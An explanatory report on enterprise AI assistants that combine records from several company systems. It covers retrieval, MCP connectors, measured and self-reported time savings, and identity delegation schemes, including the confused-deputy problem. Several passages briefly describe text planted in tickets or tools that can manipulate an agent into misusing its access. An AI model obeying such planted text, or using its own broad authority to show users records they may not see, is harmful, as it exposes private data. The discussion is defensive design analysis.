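# AI assistants that query several internal company systems for a user: benefits, access control and checking the answers

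## How an assistant answers a question from several company systems

An enterprise assistant is a language model inside a program that can call a company's software systems, read their records and write an answer for an employee. Companies connect such assistants to ticketing systems, equipment inventories, document stores, chat and customer databases, so that one answer can draw on all of them. The assistant depends on retrieval, in which the program finds relevant records or passages and places them in the model's input before the model answers. Without retrieval, the model's answer about the state of the company is a guess. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model then suggests a list of steps, and the user opens the calendar, finds the document and creates the ticket by hand.

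Current products include the Company Knowledge plugin in ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google's Gemini Enterprise, Slack's enterprise search and Atlassian's Rovo. OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* and Microsoft's *Connectors overview* both describe an assistant that searches a company's linked sources for material the user has permission to see, and can include links to those sources in its answer. Software called a connector links the assistant to each source. Microsoft offers more than 100 ready-made connectors.

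### Why the information is scattered

Companies buy different software for different tasks. Atlassian's marketing gives typical examples: sales data in Salesforce, service tickets in ServiceNow, and project timelines in Wrike or Asana. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional financial-technology company generated to test assistants. Its Salesforce system held 250 customer accounts and 2,500 deals, its Zendesk help desk held 3,000 support tickets, and its Jira system held 9,880 engineering work items. Three other systems held 3,506 recorded calls, 1,918 chat messages and 2,367 documents. A second sales system, HubSpot, held copies of most of the deals, some with a different amount or closing date.

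Each system also numbers its records differently. Ahmed (2026) points out in *Beyond Document Retrieval* that one customer may have separate numbers for billing, the contract and the service. A query that uses the wrong number will fail or, worse, return the wrong records.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two checks on a request for a record. Authentication establishes who or what is making the request, and authorization determines whether that requester may do this particular thing. Most large companies have centralized authentication, so employees sign in through an identity provider, such as Microsoft Entra ID, which confirms their identity to the other applications. Authorization is mostly still handled by each application, under its own rules about who may open what. An employee with one sign-in can therefore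 have different rights in each system.

### The laptop question

Suppose an analyst on a company's security team asks which laptops still lack this month's security update, who uses each one, and whether each has an open ticket.

People asked questions like this before language models could help answer them. *IT Asset Management* (Stone, Irrechukwu and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "Which devices are vulnerable to the latest threat?" as one of its motivating examples. Many financial firms at the time put bar codes on their equipment and tracked it in a database, which could locate a computer but gave no information about its software. To get the full picture, staff had to log in to several systems, query each one and assemble a report. The guide proposed a new central system that collected data from sensors and from software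 on the machines. The question still matters because, according to a separate NIST guide on patching, attackers regularly exploit unpatched software and many organizations cannot or do not patch adequately.

In this example, the analyst's company has 1,200 laptops, of which 87 lack the update. No single record contains the answer, so the assistant has to combine records from several systems. The device-management system lists each laptop's update status under its network name and serial number. The asset inventory also lists the serial number, along with an asset tag and the employee number of the person who has the laptop. The ticketing system files tickets under email addresses, and a ticket may identify the laptop only in its text, or not at all. To match employee numbers to email addresses, the assistant needs a fourth system, the staff directory.

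### From the question to the answer

An assistant works through such a question in turns. In each turn, as Gruenbaum and colleagues describe the process, the model receives the question, its own earlier responses and the results of all earlier lookups, then writes one response that either requests tool calls or gives the final answer. A tool is a function that calls a system's programming interface. The program around the model runs the tool and returns the result for the next turn. Ahmed gives seven steps for answering a question much like the laptop one: which customers with overdue invoices also have unresolved support cases? The steps are a design example and are not based on a running system, but they are a useful guide to where things go wrong.

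The analyst's sentence is ambiguous. A laptop that has not reported its status for a month may or may not count as lacking the update, and spare machines in a cupboard may or may not be included. An "open ticket" could be any ticket from the laptop's user or only one about the update. If the model picks the wrong reading, the analyst gets an answer to a different question, even if every later step runs correctly. In Ahmed's design, the assistant records how it interpreted the question and what it was unsure of, and it asks for clarification or stops when too much is missing.

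Next the model selects systems. In the program that Gruenbaum and colleagues built, it starts with three tools: one lists the company's systems, one describes the tools of a chosen system, and one calls a tool. The model has to work out from the descriptions which system holds the answer. It may choose a poor source, such as a spreadsheet of laptops that someone saved to the document store in March. It may also query a column that does not exist, which is a lesser problem because the query visibly fails. Ahmed recommends a registry of sources, fields and valid links between them, so that the model has less to guess. The assistant can also leak information at this step. If the analyst asks about a person by name and the assistant offers two matching people, it reveals that both exist, so it has to check permissions before listing candidates.

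The assistant then calls the systems through connectors. Many of these now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and calling the tools a system offers. Before MCP, every new data source needed its own custom integration, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. In the version it released in July 2026, each request is self-contained and includes the tool's name, the arguments and the identity of the calling program. The tool's name also appears in the request's header, so a company's gateway can block the call without reading the rest of the message.

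The program sends an access token with the request, a time-limited credential that shows the system what the program may do. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, an authorization server issues the token, dealing with the user directly where necessary, and the server in front of the company system accepts it. Surapani and colleagues stress that a model only proposes a call when it selects a tool, and that something outside the model must still decide whether to allow it. In ChatGPT, the source provider's approval, the token's permissions and the workspace's list of enabled actions are separate checks, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. The most serious leak at this step occurs when the token carries the program's own broad rights instead of the analyst's, because the analyst may then receive records that the ticketing system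 would have refused to show them. One remedy is token exchange, in which the program trades the analyst's credential for one that fits the particular system.

The model may receive only part of the results it needs. If a device-management system lists 87 laptops at 50 per page and the model reads only the first page, the answer leaves out 37 laptops, yet the list looks normal. Ahmed calls this a silent data subset. Size limits in the program can have the same effect. An early version of Gruenbaum and colleagues' program allowed 8,000 characters per tool result, but a list of 87 laptops at 150 characters each needs about 13,000. Results can also include text that people have typed into tickets, and a model may mistake some of that text for an instruction.

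To link the records, the assistant needs a join key, a field that connects a record in one system to a record in another. Here the serial number joins the update status to the inventory. Ahmed warns against joining on columns that share a name in two tables but mean different things, because the join runs without an error and produces meaningless results. A bad link can also expose someone, for example by putting one employee's ticket, including what they wrote about their machine, next to a colleague's name.

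Finally, the model writes the answer and cites its sources. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* says users can see the sources behind a response, with the specific snippets and a link to each original. This works well for a sentence taken from a document, but the number 87 has no snippet because it comes from a query run with certain filters against a certain system. Ahmed lists explaining such a query to an ordinary user as an unsolved problem.

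Permissions also complicate how the assistant words its answer. If it says "I could not retrieve the ticketing data", the analyst learns that there is ticketing data they can't see. Saying nothing about the missing data may be worse. If the analyst isn't allowed to see the legal department's tickets, a lawyer's laptop with an open ticket will appear to have none, and the assistant will wrongly report "no open ticket". Ahmed thinks the assistant should refuse, explain that the answer is partial, or ask the user to narrow the question.

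Ahmed tested the effect of explicit checks between these steps in a small test with 21 invented questions, four user roles and two data sources. A direct design, which turned each question into a query and ran it, produced the right outcome 43% of the time and broke the access rules seven times. A design with checks on policy, identity and joins produced the right outcome 95% of the time and never broke the rules. On the questions that both designs answered, each was right 90% of the time, so the whole gain came from refusing or asking when appropriate. Both designs started from the same ready-made interpretation of each question and answered in under half a millisecond, too fast to have called a language model. The test therefore supports using the checks, but provides little evidence of how often a real model would make the mistakes that trigger them.

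### Copying in advance or asking at the time

Assistants connect to their sources in two main ways. With a central index, a connector copies content from every system ahead of time into one searchable store. With live queries, also called federated search, the content stays where it is and the assistant queries each system when the user asks a question. Microsoft sells both, as "synced" and "federated" connectors.

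| | Central index | Live queries |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | As old as the last sync | Current at the moment of the question |
| Speed | One fast search | As slow as the slowest system |
| Permissions | A copy of each item's access list | The source system checks the user itself |
| Coverage | Everything the connector copied, in one ranking | Whatever each system's own search can find, in separate rankings |

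An index can lag behind its source systems by hours or days. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to connectors and data stores*, Gemini Enterprise picks up new and changed items every three hours by default, and administrators can extend that interval to seven days. These incremental updates don't include deletions or changes to users and groups, which require a different kind of sync. A ticket closed at ten may still be open in the index at noon, a deleted inventory record may still appear, and an employee who left a group this morning may keep that group's access in the index for a while. Database tables can lag further. Google Cloud's *Import from BigQuery* lists automatic refresh intervals of one, three or five days. In the week of a security update, when the number of unpatched laptops changes by the hour, a three-day-old copy is close to useless for the analyst.

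Live queries avoid all of that. According to Slack's *Enterprise Search*, each result depends on the user's permissions at the time of the question. Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview* describes a design that leaves all permission enforcement to the source system. Live queries do require more identity setup. Microsoft requires a link between the outside service and its identity provider so that Copilot can query on behalf of the signed-in user.

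Glean makes the most forceful case against live queries, though it sells an index and has an obvious interest in the matter. Glean's *So, your AI vendor is building enterprise connectors* argues that the assistant queries dozens of systems in parallel and waits for the slowest, that their search interfaces vary in quality, and that nothing ranks the combined results on one scale. Google, which offers both designs, concedes much of this. Its documentation warns that search quality may be lower without an index, and a guide to *Gemini Enterprise* on its developer forum describes live results as slower and siloed.

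Vendors differ on whether assistants should query systems live or search synced copies of their data. OpenAI retired its administrator-managed synced connectors on October 16, 2026, and pointed customers to its real-time apps, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). Microsoft offers synced connectors and has declared its live ones generally available, according to Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *RM501120*. Atlassian promotes connectors that copy outside data into a central graph. For the laptop question, it seems fairly clear that the assistant should query update status and tickets live and use an index, if there is one, to find the document that sets out the company's patching rules.

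### Finding a passage and computing an answer

Ahmed distinguishes questions whose answers are written in a document, such as "What is our company's return policy?", from questions whose answers the assistant has to compute, such as "How many open orders does Acme Corp have?"

The standard retrieval method suits the return policy but not the laptops. Software cuts documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also turns the question into a vector, then passes the model the *k* chunks with the nearest vectors, where *k* might be 10 or 20. Even if every laptop had its own page and the search worked perfectly, the 20 nearest pages would cover at most 20 of the 87 laptops, or 23%. Nothing in those pages would indicate that the other 67 were missing.

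*Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) reports tests of a larger *k* on several retrieval systems. More of the relevant chunks reached the model, in some cases far more, but the answers did not become correspondingly more accurate, and one system's accuracy eventually fell as irrelevant material accumulated. Part of the problem is how models read the text they receive. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), which covers counting, sorting, ranking and finding extremes across a whole collection, documents models that skipped items or compared numbers wrongly even when they had all the necessary information. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), the best model, Qwen3-235B, scored 92.3% when the answer was in a single document and 75.5% when it had to combine several, with about 128,000 tokens (word fragments) of input text.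 The study's examples of the harder type are ordinary office questions, such as how many contracts expire this quarter and which employees have pending reviews.

Newer models read better than that one, but the gap remains when they have to work by reading alone. Gruenbaum and colleagues gave current models 27 questions about their fictional company, all with exact answers. One asked what percentage of accounts in each customer size class had an urgent ticket still open, which requires matching 250 accounts in Salesforce against 3,000 tickets in Zendesk. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, calling tools and reading the results, got 8 of the 27 right. GPT-5.6 Sol got 1. In an earlier round with nine models, a smaller company and tighter limits, the main difficulty was chained lookups. The models were right 92.6% of the time on questions that only selected records by some condition, but 3.7% of the time when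 each lookup needed the result of the one before. The laptop question is of this second kind, since it goes from serial number to employee number to email address to ticket.

The researchers then let the models run code, so a model could write a short script that fetched every page of records, joined them and did the arithmetic. Only the printed result came back into the model's input. GPT-6 Astra rose from 8 correct answers to 24, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 1 to 22. Each model had one attempt per question, so small differences mean little, but these gains are large. Code did not help the weakest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which went from 1 to 0.

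Ahmed claims that true joins across separate systems remain unsolved without a common query layer, and that current designs can only set two lists side by side. These scores suggest that a script can do the job of that layer. However, the simulated systems of Gruenbaum and colleagues all draw on one consistent set of records, so a customer in Salesforce nearly always has matching details in Zendesk. Real companies' records are rarely so consistent, and a script will join records even when they don't match.

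Code also doesn't help much when the record itself is misleading. The same researchers wrote eight further questions in which the obvious field was wrong and the correct answer was elsewhere, for instance in a remark on a recorded sales call. Running code did not raise the two best models' scores on these questions. Code also makes a single mistaken permission expose far more data, because a script can read thousands of records at once. In the experiment, the scripts had no direct network access and sent every request through the assistant's program to read-only systems.

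A script leaves a record that a reviewer can check. *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code* (2026) describes assistants that write their retrieval steps as a Python program, which saves every intermediate value. In one failed case, the question was whether Northwestern University and Middlebury College are both private. The program looked up each school and correctly stored "yes" for both, but it then passed the two values to the language model for the final verdict, and the model answered "No". A reviewer can quickly find the faulty step in the trace and fix it by having the code combine the two values. In the analyst's laptop example, the script should likewise produce the count of 87, and the model should only copy it into the answer.

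## How much time the assistant saves, and on which questions

Microsoft has run two randomized trials on work much like the laptop question. The assistant reduced the time IT administrators needed by about 30% in one and 43% in the other. In the first trial, most of the saving came from open-ended questions, where people had to collect facts from several screens and write them up. Multiple-choice questions took longer with the assistant than without it. Other large studies mostly cover email and documents, or rely on users' own estimates of the time they saved.

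### Measured savings

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) gave 181 freelancers about two hours of troubleshooting work. Everyone could use Microsoft's administration screens for sign-ins and devices, which held simulated data for a small organization. A randomly chosen half also had Security Copilot, an assistant built into those screens. One task was to identify which of seven users had signed in with a compliant device on a certain date. Another was to explain which access policies had caused that day's failed sign-ins.

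| Type of question | Minutes with assistant | Minutes without | Points with assistant | Points without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 17.0 | 43.8 | 1.66 of 3 | 0.67 of 3 |
| Select all that apply | 15.3 | 20.1 | 3.30 of 4 | 2.71 of 4 |
| Multiple choice | 12.0 | 9.6 | 2.01 of 4 | 1.80 of 4 |

The assistant responded more slowly than an ordinary page, which matters most when the question is quick to answer. People also spent a long time on the first multiple-choice question, probably because they were still learning how to use the assistant for it. Without that question, the two groups' times did not differ significantly.

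The times in the "minutes without" column are estimates. The unassisted group was less accurate, so Bono and Xu fitted a straight line to its times and scores and calculated how long it would have needed to match the assisted group. For the open-ended questions, they had to extend the line to a score two and a half times the group's average, so the 43.8-minute estimate is much less reliable than the 20.1-minute one. Although the assisted group did much better on the open-ended questions, its answers still left out almost half of the key facts.

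*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) tested an assistant that suggests changes to a company's sign-in rules. The 162 participants were again freelancers, but most had more than three years' experience in identity management. The assisted group finished four tasks in 40 minutes on average, and the unassisted group took 62. After a similar adjustment for accuracy, the time saving was 43%. The assisted group also scored 2.66 points out of 4, compared with 1.80 for the unassisted group.

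One of the four tasks closely resembles the analyst's problem. Participants had to find the new employees whom the existing security policies did not cover, and add them. Scores averaged 0.76 out of 1 with the assistant and 0.49 without it. But anyone who picked the right policy and at least half of the right people got full marks. By that standard, an analyst who found 44 of the 87 unpatched laptops would have got full marks too.

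In the hardest task, people compared the company's policies with a recommended list and reported which were missing. Bono and colleagues scored this with F1, which combines the share of reported gaps that were real with the share of real gaps that people reported, and has a maximum of 1. The assisted group scored 0.46, much better than the unassisted group's 0.15 but still far too low for anyone to act on the list without checking it. The trial did not measure whether people trusted the assistant too much.

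Microsoft staff designed and wrote up both trials of their employer's products. The unassisted groups could use other AI tools, and a quarter of their participants did in the first trial, which made the comparison less favorable to the assistant. But the participants knew nothing about the simulated company. An administrator who knows the systems well would probably do the manual work faster, so the assistant would save less time.

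*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), whose authors include Microsoft researchers, reports the largest experiment, which covered 7,137 workers at 66 firms over six months. Workers chosen at random got access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into email, meeting and writing software. In the last three months, the 80% of them who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the amount or type of work people did. The result is good evidence that an assistant can reduce time spent on email, but it provides little guidance on how long people take to match a device record to a ticket.

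### Savings that users report

People tend to overestimate how much time an assistant saves them. In Bono and Xu's trial, the measured saving was about 18 minutes, but 65% of the assistant's users thought they had saved more than 20 minutes, and 42% thought they had saved more than 30.

The British government's best-known figure for time saved is self-reported. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes a three-month trial with 20,000 licences across 12 public bodies. Towards the end, 7,115 users answered a survey in which they ticked a range for the time they saved each day, and the average was 26 minutes. The trial had no comparison group, and the Government Digital Service cautions against relying too heavily on self-reported savings. Microsoft's account of the trial gives the saving as nearly two weeks per person per year.

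The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 staff with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence and 2,535 without one about the time they spent on eight routine tasks. *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. Staff had volunteered for licences or been nominated by colleagues, so the department adjusted for differences between the groups. The estimate was 10 to 12 minutes before it adjusted for interest in AI.

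According to the department, people who are keen on AI spend longer on such tasks anyway, which hides part of the saving. That may be true, but the survey asked about their interest after months of use, when Copilot itself could have raised it. An estimate that changes this much when one variable is added also isn't very reliable. The 19 minutes is an average over the eight tasks, and the separate estimates for those tasks add up to more than two and a half hours a day. That is hard to believe when only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour.

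For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade asked holders of 1,000 licences to keep a diary for one week of a three-month pilot. It analyzed 300 diaries, in which people noted how long each task took and guessed how long it would have taken without Copilot. If someone did not use the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time as a loss. This correction reduced the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6.

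The two departments' results differ on which work benefits most. In the Business and Trade diaries, drafting a document saved 1.3 hours per task and searching for existing information saved 0.7. At Work and Pensions, searching saved the most, at 26 minutes a day, while producing or editing written material saved 20. Some Work and Pensions staff complained that a search returned irrelevant documents that only shared a word with their request. Neither department separated searches for one document from questions that need records from several systems, so the 26 minutes can't be used as an estimate for the laptop question.

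Business and Trade also watched 11 people work, six with Copilot and five without. Those with Copilot summarized reports faster, in under 13 minutes against almost 42, and more accurately. In Excel they were slower (25 minutes against 21) and less accurate (1.5 points out of 5 against 2.7), although the diaries had shown a saving on data analysis. With so few people, the difference could easily be one of skill, and Copilot in late 2024 was much weaker than current assistants that write and run code. Still, the observed tasks suggest that people can report saving time in a diary on work that actually takes them longer.

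The department found no robust evidence that the time saved made anyone more productive, but it had collected little data on this. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed an improvement either.

### How many people use these assistants

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Data Agent Benchmark, a test for assistants that query databases. The paper reports that Uber's query tool, QueryGPT, handles over 1.2 million interactive queries a month and that thousands of OpenAI employees use an internal data assistant.

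*QueryGPT* (Johnson, Busch and Khune, 2024), Uber's own description of its query-writing tool, estimates that an employee needs about 10 minutes to write a query by hand and 3 minutes with the tool. It also reports that 78% of users said the tool saved them time. QueryGPT was in limited release at the time, with about 300 users a day. The paper's figure of 1.2 million queries a month is the total for Uber's whole data platform, so it is a misreading to treat it as QueryGPT's usage.

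Wren AI, which sells a similar product, multiplied seven minutes per query by 1.2 million queries to get a saving of 140,000 hours a month. For this to be true, each of the 300 daily users would have had to run more than 130 queries a day, including weekends.

The OpenAI figure is better supported. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) reports more than 3,500 users of the company's data platform, but not how many of them use the assistant. VentureBeat, which interviewed Tang, reports that thousands of employees use the assistant every day. The team that built it told VentureBeat that, by their own estimate, it saves two to four hours per query. Tang also called the model's overconfidence a really big problem, because it often chooses a table of data and starts the analysis before checking that the table is the right one.

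Heavy use shows that people find an assistant convenient, but it doesn't prove that it is worth having, because a usage count includes wrong answers, answers nobody acted on and questions nobody needed to ask.

### The net benefit of one question

A company can estimate the value of an assistant for its own questions with a simple sum, in minutes of staff time:

**net benefit = manual time − asking time − checking time − (chance of an uncaught error × cost of that error)**

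Asking time includes waiting for the answer and rewording the question. The chance of an error means the extra chance compared with doing the work by hand. It can be negative because people also make mistakes. In both Microsoft trials, the unassisted group made more mistakes than the assisted group.

The next two example questions come from the analyst's company, and all the numbers are invented. The first is a lookup of who has the laptop with a certain asset tag. Finding this by hand takes 6 minutes in two systems. If the answer is wrong, the analyst emails the wrong colleague and loses 10 minutes.

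The second question is which laptops lack the security update. There are 87 on the list, and this time the company will disconnect all of them from the network tonight. Compiling the list by hand takes 90 minutes. If the list is badly wrong, a dozen or so people can't work the next morning and the help desk has to reconnect them, which takes up 1,500 minutes in total.

| Question and check | Manual | Asking | Checking | Expected cost of error | Net benefit |
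|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, no check | 6 | 1 | 0 | 10% × 10 = 1 | +4 |
| Lookup, open the cited record | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 2% × 10 = 0.2 | +4.3 |
| Cut-off list, no check | 90 | 5 | 0 | 20% × 1,500 = 300 | −215 |
| Cut-off list, look up all 87 laptops | 90 | 5 | 87 | 1% × 1,500 = 15 | −17 |
| Cut-off list, review the query and a sample | 90 | 5 | 25 | 2% × 1,500 = 30 | +30 |

The assistant is worth using for the lookup with or without a check, but whether it is worth using for the cut-off list depends on the check. Without one, the expected damage is more than three times the work saved. Looking up every laptop on the list reduces the risk but takes almost as long as compiling the list by hand. It would also miss any laptop the assistant had left off, and the table doesn't include the damage from such omissions. Reviewing the query and a sample leaves a gain of half an hour, provided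 that this shorter check catches most errors.

The assistant stops saving time once checking takes longer than the manual time minus the asking time and the time expected to be lost to remaining errors. When the analyst looks up all 87 laptops, that limit is 90 − 5 − 15 = 70 minutes, or about 48 seconds per laptop. Some users at the Department for Work and Pensions said that verifying the output had cancelled the time saved, and one thought it would have been better to do the job manually from the start.

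This is also a reason to be cautious about the 30% and 43% figures from the Microsoft trials. They include only the checking that participants chose to do, and a mistake could cost participants at most part of a bonus. An analyst about to disconnect 87 colleagues should check more, and so will save less time.

The sum works less well for questions that nobody would have answered by hand. Tang argues that answering these is the larger benefit, because people at OpenAI can now get analyses they could not have done before, however much time they had. The Department for Business and Trade counted such extra tasks as time lost. Neither rule suits every case. If the analyst would never have spent 90 minutes on a list, the assistant hasn't saved 90 minutes, and the first term should be the answer's value to the company, which may be high if the list prevents a break-in or zero if nobody reads it.

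The company must also pay for licences and spend staff time connecting the systems. Suppose the connection takes 200 hours of staff time and a typical question is a lookup that saves a net 4 minutes. The company would then need 3,000 such questions to recover the staff time alone. A security team that asks 20 a week would take almost three years, while a help desk that asks 200 a day would take 15 working days.

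## Whose identity the assistant uses when it connects

An assistant can do harm by showing employees records they aren't entitled to see. Whether this can happen depends first on the identity the assistant uses. When it queries the ticketing system about the 87 people with unpatched laptops, the system selects what to return based on the credential sent with the request. That credential may represent the assistant itself, the analyst, or the analyst acting through the assistant.

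### Four ways to connect

The simplest arrangement is a service account, which belongs to the assistant and has the same permissions whoever is asking. An administrator sets it up once in each system. Because employees might ask about anything, the account tends to end up with permission to read almost everything. The ticketing system then gives the assistant the same access for an intern as for the security chief, and logs every lookup under the assistant's account. To find out who asked, an investigator has to match the lookup times against the assistant's own log, if it keeps one.

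Alternatively, each employee can create a personal key in each system and store it with the assistant. A key is a long string that a program uses like a password. The ticketing system then applies the analyst's own permissions, but the key often carries all of them, including the right to change or delete tickets. The log shows the analyst's name and may not show whether a person or a program made the request. According to Descope, which sells identity software, companies have traditionally connected applications either with keys that never expire or by asking users to approve every integration.

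An analyst can approve the assistant's access to a ticketing system through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program limited access to their data in another. The assistant sends the analyst's browser to the ticketing system, where the analyst signs in and approves a list of permissions. The ticketing system then issues an access token and often a refresh token, which the assistant can use to get new access tokens without asking the analyst again. This is called delegated access because the assistant uses the analyst's permissions or a subset of them.

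User consent works well for one person and one application, but it scales badly. A company with 1,000 employees and four connected systems would need 4,000 separate approvals. According to the Model Context Protocol project, security teams then can't enforce a consistent policy, there is no central audit trail, and an employee can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* adds that people who get constant requests start approving them blindly.

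The identity provider can manage the delegation instead. An administrator decides once which groups of employees may use the assistant with which systems, and the employees see no approval screens.

| | Service account | Stored key per user | User consent | Managed by the identity provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity at the source system | The assistant | The user | The user, through a named application | The user, through a named application that the company has approved |
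| What one stolen credential exposes | Everything the assistant can read, for all users | Everything the key allows that user | The approved permissions of one user, for longer if the thief has the refresh token | The approved permissions of one user in one system, until the token expires |
| How to cut off one user | Block the user in the assistant, since the account itself serves everyone | Delete that user's key in every system | Withdraw that user's approval in every system | Change one setting at the identity provider, then wait for existing tokens to expire or revoke them |
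| What the source system's log can show | The assistant | The user | The user and the application | The user and the application, with a matching entry at the identity provider |

If the assistant stores keys or refresh tokens, an attacker who breaks into its storage could get all 4,000 of them. Managed access reduces the number of stored credentials because the assistant doesn't need a long-lived one for each system, although it may still keep one refresh token per user from the identity provider.

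A company can use different methods for different systems. In *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, Stevens (2026) chooses the method separately for each server. One query runs with the employee's authority, while calls to Google's BigQuery data warehouse use the agent's own identity. A service account is reasonable for material that every user of the assistant is allowed to read, such as the company's patching rules. It may also be the only practical option for a report that runs at night, when nobody is signed in. The company then has to make sure that everyone who receives the report is allowed to see all of it.

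### The confused deputy

The main danger of a service account is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output from the compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there.

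The same directory contained the company's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had both its own permission and the customer's, and no way to specify which one it was using for each file. Checking file names would not have solved this. A rule against writing debugging output to the compiler's directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to do so. If the rule covered only that one file name, other sensitive files would have remained exposed, and someone would have had to update the list whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed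 more than two.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are single objects that both identify a file and give permission to use it. A customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing records could not pass one for those records.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, turn the problem into a condition. They write R for the set of all permissions, so that (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a resource for a signed-in user and

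**(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R**

In one example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to open the HR database, but the agent is, because it needs access for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who is not entitled to the result.

With a service account, the assistant may be able to read many records that the user isn't entitled to see. If the account can read 100,000 tickets and the analyst is entitled to 60,000 of them, only the assistant's own safeguards keep the other 40,000 from the analyst. An instruction telling the model to check who is asking is a weak safeguard, because the model can misread the request or follow misleading text. With delegated access, the assistant's permissions for each request are a subset of the user's, so it can't read records that the user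 isn't entitled to see.

This removes the problem only as Siu and colleagues define it. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) also uses "confused deputy" for an agent that misuses its legitimate access because planted text has manipulated it. Using the analyst's own token does not prevent this. Delegated access also reproduces any mistake in the analyst's permissions. If the ticketing system wrongly lets the analyst open HR tickets, the assistant can open them too.

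### The managed flow, message by message

Managed access is based on *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, a draft standard by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) that is informally called Cross-App Access. It relies on the assistant and the ticketing system already trusting the same identity provider to sign employees in. Before anyone can use it, an administrator has to register the assistant with both the identity provider and the ticketing system, and allow it to act for users with a set of permissions.

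The analyst opens the assistant, which sends the browser to the identity provider for sign-on. The provider checks the password and any second factor, then returns an identity token, a signed statement of who has logged in. The token is issued for the assistant, so the ticketing system should not accept it as a credential.

The assistant sends the identity token back to the identity provider and asks for a grant that it can take to the ticketing system. The request names that system and can list the permissions the assistant wants, such as reading tickets. The identity provider checks that the token is valid, that it was issued for the program now making the request, and that the administrator's policy allows the assistant to act for the analyst in the ticketing system. It can approve fewer permissions than the assistant asked for, or require the analyst to sign in again more securely.

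If the identity provider approves the request, it returns an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant. A JWT (JSON Web Token) is a signed block of text that another server can verify. The grant specifies the analyst, the assistant, the ticketing system, the approved permissions and an expiry time. In the draft's examples, it is valid for 300 seconds. The assistant can't open any tickets with the grant alone.

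**Grant for access token.** The assistant presents the grant to the ticketing system's authorization server and proves its own identity with a separate credential. Atlassian, which has built this for its Rovo MCP server, says it checks that the grant is of the right type, unexpired, addressed to Atlassian and signed by an identity provider that the customer's administrator has configured. It also checks that the program presenting the grant is the one named in it. A thief who copies the grant therefore can't redeem it without also having the assistant's credential.

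The server then has to work out which of its accounts belongs to the analyst. Atlassian says this is much more complex than it sounds, because the identity provider might identify a person by an internal number, an email address or some other label. Atlassian accepts only grants with a verified identity claim. If the server picked a colleague's account by mistake, the assistant would get the colleague's permissions, and the later checks would still pass.

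Finally, the ticketing system applies its own policy. It can reject the request or reduce the permissions again, even though the identity provider has approved them. If it accepts the request, it issues its own access token.

The assistant sends the access token with its request for tickets. The ticketing system's data server checks that its own authorization server issued the token and that the token covers the request. The data server does not directly trust the identity provider. Atlassian wanted this separation so that its individual products would not have to trust tokens from outside.

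In this flow, the identity provider decides whether the assistant may connect to the ticketing system on this analyst's behalf, and the ticketing system decides what the assistant can access there.

### How far adoption has got

On June 18, 2026, the Model Context Protocol project announced that its version of this flow, an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, was stable. Okta was then the only supported identity provider. Anthropic had added the extension to Claude, and Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, also supported it. Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase supported it on the server side, and Slack was working on it.

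The list has grown since. In September 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation described an implementation for Keycloak, an open-source identity provider. The identity vendor EmpowerID says its product can both issue and accept the grants. Vendors on the list may not offer the feature to every customer, and Atlassian described its support as a private beta.

The extension only helps if the identity provider, the assistant and the source system all support it and work together. The Model Context Protocol project has set up a group to collect reports of combinations that don't. For the laptop question, the analyst's company might get managed access to Jira tickets but have a device-management system that doesn't support the extension. The draft lets an assistant try the managed flow first and, if that fails, ask the user for consent.

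The underlying specification is also unfinished. It is a working draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards and can still change it. The latest version, 04, is dated May 21, 2026, and was set to expire on November 22. A company buying connectors now should ask which version each vendor supports and see the whole chain work with its own identity provider.

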